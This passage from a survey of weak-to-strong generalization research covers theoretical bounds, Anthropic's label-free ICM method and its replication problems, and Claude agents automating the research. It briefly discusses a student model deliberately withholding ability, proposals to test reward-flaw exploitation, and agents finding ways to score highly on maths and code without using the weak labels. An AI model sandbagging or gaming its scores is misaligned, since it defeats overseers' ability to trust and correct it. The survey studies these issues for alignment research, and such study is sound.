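| 4. The ending had me in tears, and I loved it. | None | Positive |
| 5. Horrible script. I walked out. | Negative | Negative |
| 6. The script was so bad that I left. | None | Negative |

Suppose the student's representation places paraphrases so close together that the student has to give reviews 1 to 4 the same answer. Calling them all positive contradicts only one of the rule's labels, while calling them all negative contradicts two, so the student that fits the labels best calls them positive. This corrects review 3 and extends the right answer to review 4. The student likewise learns from review 5 to call review 6 negative.

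A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible." It would match all four of the rule's labels, including the wrong one on review 3, and would have no basis for labeling reviews 4 and 6. The two cases have the same teacher and data and differ only in the student's representation.

To make this precise, Hunter Lang and colleagues defined expansion, which measures how thoroughly correctly and wrongly labeled examples are mixed together. Take a large enough group of correctly labeled examples, such as half of them. With an expansion of *c*, the neighbors of that group must include more than *c*/2 of the wrongly labeled examples. If α is the teacher's error rate and the student treats neighbors alike, then under some further conditions

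$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Disagreement with the teacher raises the bound on the student's error here but lowers it in Charikar and colleagues' result. The two results are consistent because they cover different students. This inequality applies to any student that gives neighboring inputs similar predictions, including one whose departures from the teacher's labels are mistakes, so the improvement has to come from expansion. Charikar and colleagues considered only the best-fitting student, whose remaining disagreement with the teacher must bring it closer to the truth.

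Hunter Lang and colleagues tested the theory on real film reviews with the same rule, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to generate neighbors. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation. The table gives the student's worst results over five training runs and the bound calculated from a tighter version of the inequality.

| True class | Rule's error where it gives a label | Bound on student's error there | Student's error there | Student's error where the rule gives no label |
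|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. The student corrected the rule on the negative reviews, as the bound guaranteed. It did slightly worse than the rule on the positive reviews, for which the bound gave no guarantee. On unlabeled reviews of both classes, it did much better than guessing. The evidence is thin because it covers only two classes from one dataset, and the calculation uses true labels. Finding the exact expansion is impractical, so Hunter Lang and colleagues estimated it by random search. Still, few theories in this area have been tested on both a success and a failure.

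Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, built on this result by asking which examples let the student correct the teacher's mistakes. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher recognizes, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The student can then label examples that contain only the hard pattern. This suggests collecting more of these overlapping examples, which may be cheaper than improving the teacher.

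### Errors the student fits but does not use

In these accounts, the student fails to fit some of the teacher's wrong labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example in which the student fits nearly all of the wrong labels and still outperforms the teacher. The teacher receives the true answer mixed with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40, while one of the student's features is the true answer.

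The teacher's best prediction is 0.6 times the true answer plus some noise. If the true answers have an average square of 1, the missing 0.4 adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the teacher's mean squared error and the noise adds 0.24, for a total of 0.40. The student trains on these predictions. Its clean feature reproduces the 0.6 times the true answer, and it uses thousands of irrelevant features to memorize the noise in each training example. On a new example the memorized noise almost cancels out, so the student predicts about 0.6 times the true answer and has an error of about 0.16.

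Researchers call this benign overfitting because the model memorizes noise with little harm to its answers on new examples. The results also match the disagreement bound, since the student and teacher disagree by 0.24 on new examples and 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. They hardly disagree on the training examples, so a developer who measured disagreement there would conclude that the student had learned nothing beyond its teacher.

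*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) shows that a student can approach perfect accuracy even when its teacher's labels are barely better than coin flips and the student could imitate the teacher perfectly. In the paper's setting, the correct label depends on one hidden direction among a huge number of features, and the student's pretraining made that direction more prominent than the teacher's pretraining did. The student fits every weak label using the smallest possible coefficients, which favors prominent directions.

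Its accuracy on new examples depends on λ, the ratio of true signal to contamination in what it has learned:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda)$$

Accuracy is 53% at a ratio of 0.1, 75% at a ratio of 1, and 97% at a ratio of 10. Each weak label contains a little of the signal, and a student with suitable features can combine it across many labels. In the theory, as the problem grows, accuracy becomes either near-perfect or no better than random guessing, depending on whether there are enough weak labels. But once labels far outnumber features, Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher instead of outperforming it.

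Wu and Sahai give two reasons why language models don't jump from guessing to perfection like this: the sharp jump appears only in the limit of infinite size, and real tasks rarely line up with a single prominent direction. OpenAI's Superalignment grants helped fund this paper, published five months after the team closed, and the work of Hunter Lang and colleagues.

### Early stopping and the limits on improvement

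Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can outperform its teacher without any pretrained knowledge. Both models compute fixed random features of the input, and training changes only how these are combined. The student is stronger because it has many more features. The teacher learns from correct answers as well as its few features allow. The student then starts with its trainable weights at zero and trains on the teacher's answers.

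A student of this kind learns broad patterns quickly and fine detail slowly. If the true task consists of broad patterns and the teacher's errors are mostly fine detail, the student learns the task before it learns the errors. Training has to stop between the two, because a student with unlimited features that keeps training eventually reproduces the teacher exactly.

Even perfect filtering would leave the student with an error of about *e*², where *e* is the teacher's error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Because the teacher does the best it can with its features, its answers are the sum of (1 − *e*) times the truth and a part unrelated to the truth. The first part is too small, which adds *e*² to the error, and the unrelated part adds *e*(1 − *e*), for a total of *e*. Perfect filtering would remove all of the unrelated part, but training on answers that are too small does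 not teach the student to make them larger. The figures in the earlier example fit this relation, since 0.40² = 0.16.

Medvedev and colleagues proved that in their model the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.30 can't produce a student with an error below 0.0675. They also proved a limit for chains in which each student teaches the next, which is relevant to plans for each generation of AI to help align the next. These limits don't apply to students that start with useful pretrained knowledge, which are the kind alignment researchers mainly care about.

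In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated that a student's error can be as low as the square of its teacher's, up to a constant factor. In one case, the teacher's error falls in proportion to 1/*d* as the number of input dimensions *d* grows, while the student's falls in proportion to 1/*d*². Their result for networks depends on an approximation they did not prove, though it matched their simulations closely.

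Tasks with several components are harder, because each component has its own best stopping time. In one example, the teacher's error falls as 1/*d*³ and the best student's as 1/*d*⁵, not the 1/*d*⁶ that squaring the teacher's error would give. In another, a small part of the task is too complex for the teacher to represent. No stopping time then improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor, because filtering out the teacher's mistakes doesn't recover the missing part.

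### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Recent work has weakened the link between this effect and having a stronger student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the student and teacher the same features and trained both to completion, without early stopping. The student still outperformed the teacher, but only when the number of weak labels was within a certain range. With too few labels it had too little signal, and with too many it learned the teacher's noise. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student is deliberately made weaker than the teacher, for example by training for fewer steps, and this limitation removes the teacher's noise.

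A student that beats its teacher may only have smoothed out the teacher's random errors, without using any knowledge of its own. Evidence from language models suggests that more than smoothing is involved, since Yao and colleagues found that students built from early pretraining snapshots failed to beat their teachers. Experimenters should still check for smoothing, for instance by training a second student that is no more capable than the teacher.

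In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on a teacher's labels can change the scaling law of the test error, so that the student's error falls faster with scale than the teacher's.

Other theorists now study networks that learn their own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple image network teaching one that can represent more complicated patterns. When labels are scarce, the student memorizes them, which can be harmless or harmful depending on the number of examples and the strength of the patterns in them. Stopping training early helps when labels are plentiful.

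*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) comes closest to elicitation. Its student already has features for several tasks, and weak labels for one task bring out the matching feature without erasing the others. The accuracy the student can reach depends partly on how much of the training data belongs to that task. This could explain why OpenAI's students did better at reward modeling after first training on the text of ChatGPT responses. The extra text may have focused them on the relevant task.

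### Comparing the theories with language models

The theories are consistent with several qualitative patterns in the experiments. Burns and colleagues found that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors, and that the confidence loss worked mainly by reducing imitation. Goel and colleagues found larger gains with supervisors less similar to the student. In OpenAI's reward modeling experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as the student began to copy its supervisor, much as the early-stopping theory would predict.

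The size of the gains is harder to compare between theory and experiment. Most of the theorems concern squared error in simple models, while the experiments report accuracy after fine-tuning an entire language model. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors got 20.8% of questions wrong. Applied loosely to these results, the theoretical limit would be the square of that error rate, or about 4%. The students still got 17.5% wrong, so something other than this limit seems to be holding them back.

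No theory predicted that students would recover so much of the gap on language tasks and so little in reward modeling. There are possible explanations in hindsight. The smallest chess supervisors may have been unable to represent the important patterns, so their labels contained nothing for the student to refine, and preference labels may have few correctly labeled neighbors. Testing these explanations would require measuring the teacher's missing patterns or the data's expansion. Both measurements need correct answers, as does finding the best stopping time, which Oliveira and Paquette showed varies with the task. A developer whose task can't be checked would therefore know which conditions would help but couldn't confirm that they hold.

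### Systematic human error and withheld ability

Some of the theories allow the teacher to make systematic errors. Charikar and colleagues place no restriction on the teacher's mistakes, and Hunter Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher gives the same wrong label every time it sees the same example. But each proof relies on an assumption that separates those mistakes from the truth. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student cannot express the mistakes. A model trained on human writing can probably express human mistakes very well, in which case the student's disagreement with the teacher and the guaranteed gain both shrink toward zero.

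In Hunter Lang and colleagues' theory, a student can correct its teacher's wrong labels only if neighboring examples are labeled correctly. If review 2 said "horrible" instead of "incredible", the rule would mislabel two of the three labeled reviews in that group. The best-fitting student would then call all four negative and get review 1 wrong, even though the rule labeled it correctly. Human evaluators who miss a certain kind of bug tend to miss it in every similar program, so the neighbors may be mislabeled as well. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly interprets the theory to mean that students inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows correction.

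*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) is one of two papers that address bias directly. It works out when a student still improves if teachers and training data over-represent some groups, which can teach a model to rely on misleading cues. It assumes that both models could represent the true answer, so their errors come from learning on limited data. This differs from the case of a person with a settled misconception, who would keep making the same mistake however much data they saw.

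*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) presents more pessimistic results. If the pretrained model and the weak labels are both biased, training on the weak labels does not converge to the truth even with unlimited data. Mixing the model's answers with the labels generally fails as well. If the answers are too low by 1 and the labels too high by 3, a mixture of three parts model to one part label would be exactly right, but nobody could choose those proportions without knowing the truth. The paper proposes a procedure with better guarantees but acknowledges that it is impractical. None of these theories has yet been tested with people as the teachers.

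None of these theories models a student that deliberately withholds ability. Such a student isn't trying to match the teacher's labels as closely as possible, so the disagreement bound does not apply, and its disagreement with the teacher could mean improvement or sabotage.

Hunter Lang and colleagues' theorem for unlabeled examples offers slightly more, because it covers any student that fits the weak labels and treats similar examples alike, regardless of why it does so. If the questions people can't check have close paraphrases among those they can, a student that answers correctly only where people can check must answer some near-identical questions differently, and a developer could look for that inconsistency. But if the unchecked questions resemble none of the checked ones, as may be true of superhuman work, the student could be consistent within each group, and the theorem would not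 rule it out.

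## Anthropic and training without outside labels, 2024 to 2026

When Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he wrote that his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research," as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. He described this as continuing the superalignment mission. A year later, he and others at Anthropic published a method that goes beyond the OpenAI experiments by training the strong model on labels it generates itself rather than on a weak supervisor's labels.

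### Weak-to-strong generalization in Anthropic's priorities

In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems they wanted more people to work on. It includes weak-to-strong generalization as one approach to scalable oversight. It proposes building tests with supervisors of varying quality, supervising the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answers, and comparing tasks that appear in the training data with tasks that are new to the model. The last would address OpenAI's worry about pretraining leakage.

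Another proposal addresses the problem of imitated errors. Researchers would add systematic mistakes to a reward signal, explain some of them to the model, train it on the flawed signal, and see whether it exploits the mistakes. Anthropic said its list of proposals did not describe its current projects, and that it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the directions itself.

Anthropic published about 60 entries on its Alignment Science blog between June 2024 and July 2026, and only three report research mainly about weak-to-strong generalization or closely related topics. Far more concern auditing models for bad behavior, monitoring them, or studying models that deceive. The blog doesn't cover all of the company's work, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much it works on each topic.

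In January 2026, Leike still counted weak-to-strong generalization as an area of progress. In *Alignment is not solved*, he named it, scalable oversight and unsupervised elicitation (which uses no outside labels) as areas where researchers can measure progress with performance gap recovered (PGR). He also wrote that his group had made little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic advertised fellowships in scalable oversight and five other areas. The advertisement does not name weak-to-strong generalization, though it refers applicants to the 2025 list.

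### Scoring a set of labels without an answer key

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the new method. Its coauthors included Leike and Collin Burns. Jiaxin Wen had also led the 2024 study in which RLHF made a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a pile of unlabeled questions. It looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. If the labels all reflect one concept that the model understands, such as whether a calculation is correct, then the model should be able to guess any one of them from the others. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability:

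$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}\big)$$

Here *D* is the labeled dataset, *x*_i is a question and *y*_i is its label. For each example, the algorithm puts the other examples in the model's prompt and records the probability the model gives to *y*_i. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so better sets of labels have sums closer to zero.

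A set of labels can be easy to predict for a bad reason. If every label is "true," the model will quickly pick up the pattern and predict "true" again. Wen and colleagues therefore supply simple rules about which labels contradict each other. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. The full score is

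$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

where *I*(*D*) counts the contradictions and α sets the weight of mutual predictability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

The table shows scores for four ways of labeling the statements (1) 7 × 8 = 56, (2) 7 × 8 = 54, (3) 15 + 27 = 42, and (4) 15 + 27 = 32. The scores use invented probabilities and α = 10.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | Contradictory pairs | Score |
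|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −4.2 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −6.1 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −20.4 |
| True, false, true, true | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 | −2.55 | 1 | −27.5 |

The correct labels score highest. Labeling everything true makes the labels more predictable but loses points for contradictions. The third row has every label backwards but breaks no rule, so only the model's understanding of the word "true" counts against it. In the last row, one wrong label is hard to predict from the others and also makes them harder to predict.

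### The search

Four statements have only 16 possible labelings, but a thousand have 2 to the power of 1,000, far too many to score. ICM builds up a good set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example. It can be one that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples that share a rule with labeled ones get priority.
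3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after seeing all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the highest score.
5. Compare the score of the whole set with its score before the change. Accept the change if the score rose. If it fell by an amount *d*, accept it with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.

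Suppose statement 2 is wrongly labeled true at the random start. The search then picks statement 1, and the model labels it true as well. The two statements contradict each other, so the search compares the three allowed combinations and chooses true for statement 1 and false for statement 2. Without this repair step, the old mistake could have blocked the correct new label.

The repair step is needed because the penalty alone is often too weak. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50. At that value, the all-true labeling in the table would score −14.3, higher than the correct labeling's −21.1. Step 5 occasionally accepts a worse set because it may lead to a better one. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and about a 21% chance at the thousandth.

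When the search ends, the experimenters fine-tune the pretrained model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard datasets with open Llama 3.1 models, using 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each. In GSM8K, the model judged solutions to school mathematics problems. In TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Without training or examples, the models scored close to chance, with 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca.

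On the first two datasets, ICM did about as well as training on correct labels. On Alpaca, it clearly beat training on human labels. That comparison favors ICM somewhat, because each human training label came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority of four. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but matched it with the 70-billion-parameter model. One would expect this if the method draws on knowledge from pretraining.

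A fourth task was closer to the situation that motivates the research, because the model was better at it than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify the one written by the man. Five paid annotators averaged 60% accuracy on the test questions. ICM reached 80%, the same as with correct labels. Prompting the model with human-labeled examples did much worse, but those labels were right only 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

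Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were just robust to bad labels. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's, and the models did better with ICM's labels. Burns and colleagues had found almost the reverse in December 2023, when students learned more from labels with random errors than from labels with a supervisor's errors that they could reproduce. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues put the labels in a prompt, which has room for far fewer examples than fine-tuning can use, so random errors have less chance to cancel out.

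### A reward model and an assistant

In the most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues took almost 400,000 response comparisons from Anthropic's training data for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and discarded the human preferences. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained a reward model on those to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

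They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human preferences won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one, as judged by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants were far below commercial quality. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time.

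This result was striking because reward modeling had been the weakest task in OpenAI's experiments, but a later version of the paper makes it less so. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, using either 512 or about 5,000 comparisons. Unsupervised training with ICM on 5,000 comparisons beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku but by only 6% with Sonnet. When both methods had 5,000 comparisons, ICM was slightly ahead with Haiku and behind with Sonnet.

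Human labels helped Sonnet most on two difficult parts of RewardBench, where it reached 66% and most of the other reward models scored close to chance. Wen and colleagues explain that ICM can't exceed what the model already knows, while good labels can teach it something new. They still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. That may be right, since Anthropic's annotators could judge these responses fairly well. But the stronger model benefited less from dropping human labels, and the argument for ICM depends on stronger models eventually benefiting more.

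### Concepts the model does not find salient

ICM can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word and asked the model which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not already associate mentioning the sun with a better poem.

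This failure shows what the weak supervisor contributed, even though nobody could infer such a preference without being told. Labels that are right only 70% of the time would still favor the sun poems often enough for a student model to learn the preference. Without labels, the developer can specify the intended concept only through the wording of the prompt.

The original algorithm also can't handle long inputs, because it has to fit many labeled examples into one prompt. Wen and colleagues later added a version that replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. It splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one part, uses that model to relabel the remaining part, and repeats. Where labels contradict each other, it uses the one with the highest confidence. This method closely resembles the iterative label refinement that Ye and colleagues had tested with weak supervisors, except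 that no supervisor chooses between the old labels and the new ones.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Wen and colleagues wrote that they had first thought their results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments with the labels removed from the data, and one coauthor replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, working in research programs that included Anthropic's fellowship, then tested the method's components separately on the same datasets. They measured the gap between the untrained model and the same model trained on correct labels, and how much of it each component closed.

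In prompting experiments, showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy within one point of prompting with correct labels. Random labels can't convey the right answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced. Correct labels mattered more in mathematics, where accuracy leveled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

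The best simple method asked the model for labels, made them consistent, used them as examples for another round of labeling, and repeated the process. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning, without calculating mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labeling may improve mutual predictability indirectly. Their results therefore show that ICM's elaborate search adds little on these datasets, but not that the idea behind ICM is wrong. In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who mentored the follow-up work had at first found ICM very exciting, but became more skeptical that mutual predictability was "load-bearing."

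The same doubt applies to weak-to-strong experiments on similar datasets. If a model only needs to see what the task looks like, a high PGR may have little to do with the content of the weak labels. A comparison with random labels would help separate the effect of the labels' content from the effect of seeing the task.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their labels matched in the answer key. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the dataset offers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the rule, all four must get the same label, and since they can't all be right, a model can work out that they are all wrong without knowing the answer. Removing the labels from the data would not have prevented this if the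 file still recorded which answers shared a label. The leak is more damaging because TruthfulQA was also the dataset most directly relevant to human misconceptions.

They could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Without an answer key, a developer could not have known when to stop the search. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers reported similar trouble, so the coauthor's successful replication remains hard to reconcile with these attempts.

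The amount of computation was another obstacle. Wen and colleagues had reported two to four passes through the model per example, but in a later version of their paper, those numbers refer to iterations. Each iteration takes at least one pass for every example labeled so far, so the total number of passes grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labeling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end chips, while the simple method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

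Wen and colleagues responded to the possible objection that the models had seen the test answers during pretraining. They pointed out that the untrained models scored close to chance, that they had rewritten two of the datasets as true-or-false questions, and that Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining had not included Anthropic's preference data. The first argument is weak because a low starting score may show only that the prompt was bad. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which lowers accuracy in Llama models. On the blog posts, they measured an untrained accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' paper.

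The methods also fell behind when correct labels were plentiful. Models trained on correct labels gained about 10 points of accuracy when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size, but they explain the gap in the same way as the Claude 4 Sonnet result, arguing that large amounts of correct data teach a model new things, which elicitation cannot do.

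### Less favorable conditions

All these datasets were easy in ways that real uses might not be. They had similar numbers of true and false examples, every question had an answer, and no feature of the text stood out more than the one the researchers wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of ICM, they used the low-compute repeated-labeling method and several methods that read the model's internal activations, including one trained on correct labels for an easier task.

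The researchers first tested data in which another feature was more prominent than truth. In a dataset of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning, even though the models were prompted to judge whether the claims were true. Adding signs of flattery to math solutions also lowered accuracy.

The second change was to the balance of the training data. A developer looking for sabotage by an AI system may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. The unsupervised methods did poorly at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones even when the two kinds were equally common, partly because they picked up on features such as length. They often did worse when 99% or all of the training examples were safe.

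The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions, and repeated labeling eventually classified every liberal answer as correct. This is a warning for work that applies ICM to moral judgments, such as Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, because consistent labels may reflect only the most prominent outlook in the model.

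Canavan and colleagues tried averaging many classifiers and combining unsupervised training with correct labels for easy problems. Each sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all three challenges. Their tests did not include fine-tuning, ICM's full search, standard weak-to-strong training, or models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, and some of the datasets were artificial. Still, ICM's score gives no obvious protection against the first challenge, because labels based on political leaning would predict each other very well. A developer who uses such a method where no answer key exists might not discover the failure until it does harm.

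### Without the weak supervisor

Wen and colleagues call unsupervised elicitation a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which "we seek to ignore the weak human supervision altogether." Burns had worked on finding what a model knows without using labels in 2022, before he joined OpenAI's effort. The confidence loss had already shifted part of the training signal from the weak labels to the student's own answers, and ICM removes the weak labels entirely.

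The goal is also the same, to bring out knowledge that people can't check. But the original question was whether a student can outperform its supervisor, and here there is no supervisor. Researchers also can't calculate PGR from its usual starting point, so they have to measure progress from the untrained model instead.

People still write ICM's prompt, choose the questions and decide which labels contradict each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledged in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their blog post on the method, that ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so developers still need to specify what they want. In the paper, they suggest that people could write the principles an assistant should follow, ICM could label which responses follow them, and scalable oversight could help people check that the model had interpreted the principles as intended.

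*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why training without outside labels can work. It treats ICM, debate and repeated self-labeling as ways to make a model's behavior more coherent, and argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide for choosing among coherent behaviors. It also describes the whole training process as semi-supervised, because self-labeling is only one part of it.

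A model trained without human labels can't learn an evaluator's mistakes from them, but it can still learn mistakes from human writing. The follow-up's mentor wrote in the same forum discussion that the important test was a case where a model knows what people want to hear and believes something else. If the popular answer is more prominent in the model than the true one, ICM could choose the popular answer, much as early critics feared the confidence loss would. Weak labels could help in that case if the people providing them were right more often than the popular view, but could make the problem worse if those people shared that view.

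Outside Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes training models for consistency without human labels in its research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, and calls it "unsupervised Scalable Oversight." Anthropic returned to weak supervisors in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

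## AI agents take up the problem, 2026

In the April 2026 study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days searching for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They raised performance gap recovered (PGR) on a chat task to 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a commercial Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

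Wen and colleagues call the agents automated alignment researchers. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team similarly described the system it planned to build. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the December 2023 paper, are among Wen's coauthors.

### A problem with a numerical score

An agent that runs experiments unattended needs an automatic way to tell which ones worked. Most alignment research lacks one, because a person has to decide whether an experiment measured the right thing. With PGR, a program compares the student's predictions with a hidden answer key and returns a number. Anthropic said it had deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation."

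The company also hoped the agents would find a method that worked across many subjects, which developers could use to train later agents on tasks with no answer key, such as judging whether a research project is well scoped. This is a good reason to choose weak-to-strong training over other problems that can be scored, but only if the methods work outside the experiment.

### Models, tasks and agents

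The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, the student had about 64 times as much pretraining compute as the supervisor, but the real gap is probably larger because the student belongs to a newer generation. Each training run took less than two hours.

Each task had two tests, one with questions like those in training and one with harder or less familiar questions.

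| Task | Source of training questions | Source of the less familiar test | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chat responses | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | The agents' search |
| Judge answers to mathematics problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 | Testing transfer |
| Judge whether a program is correct | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems | Testing transfer |

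The chat task is a form of reward modeling, the task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst. Wen and colleagues used it for the search because the agents found too many ways to get high scores on mathematics and code without using the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge.

Each agent had an isolated workspace, code for training and running models, and working versions of earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and saved code where the others could copy it. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the workspaces.

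Each agent also received a short, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine received none, and its agents soon converged on a few ideas, mostly forms of self-training. Wen and colleagues measured this by sorting ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy of the mix:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

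where *p*_k is the share of agents working on family *k*. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, three families of three give 1.58, and nine agents in the same family give 0. The team without directions reached almost three times the human PGR, so somewhat under 0.7. With one team in each condition, some of the difference could be luck.

In development runs, agents did worse when they were given more detailed guidance. Having to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing made them commit to full experiments before running quick tests of whether an idea had promise. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance.

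### The comparison with human researchers

Two of the study's researchers set the human score by spending seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. The best method reached 0.23.

The agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh as many. The costs may have been closer, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800, before computing.

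The tasks also differed, since the people tuned published methods while the agents could start from those tuned methods, combine them and invent new ones. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher hour for hour. A fairer test of that would give human researchers the same starting code, freedom and access to scores, and 800 hours to work. Even so, the result shows that a developer can buy a large amount of competent trial and error on a problem like this for the price of a few weeks of an expert's time.

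### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The highest-scoring of the five starts from contrast-consistent search, a technique Collin Burns worked on in 2022 for finding what a model knows without using labels.

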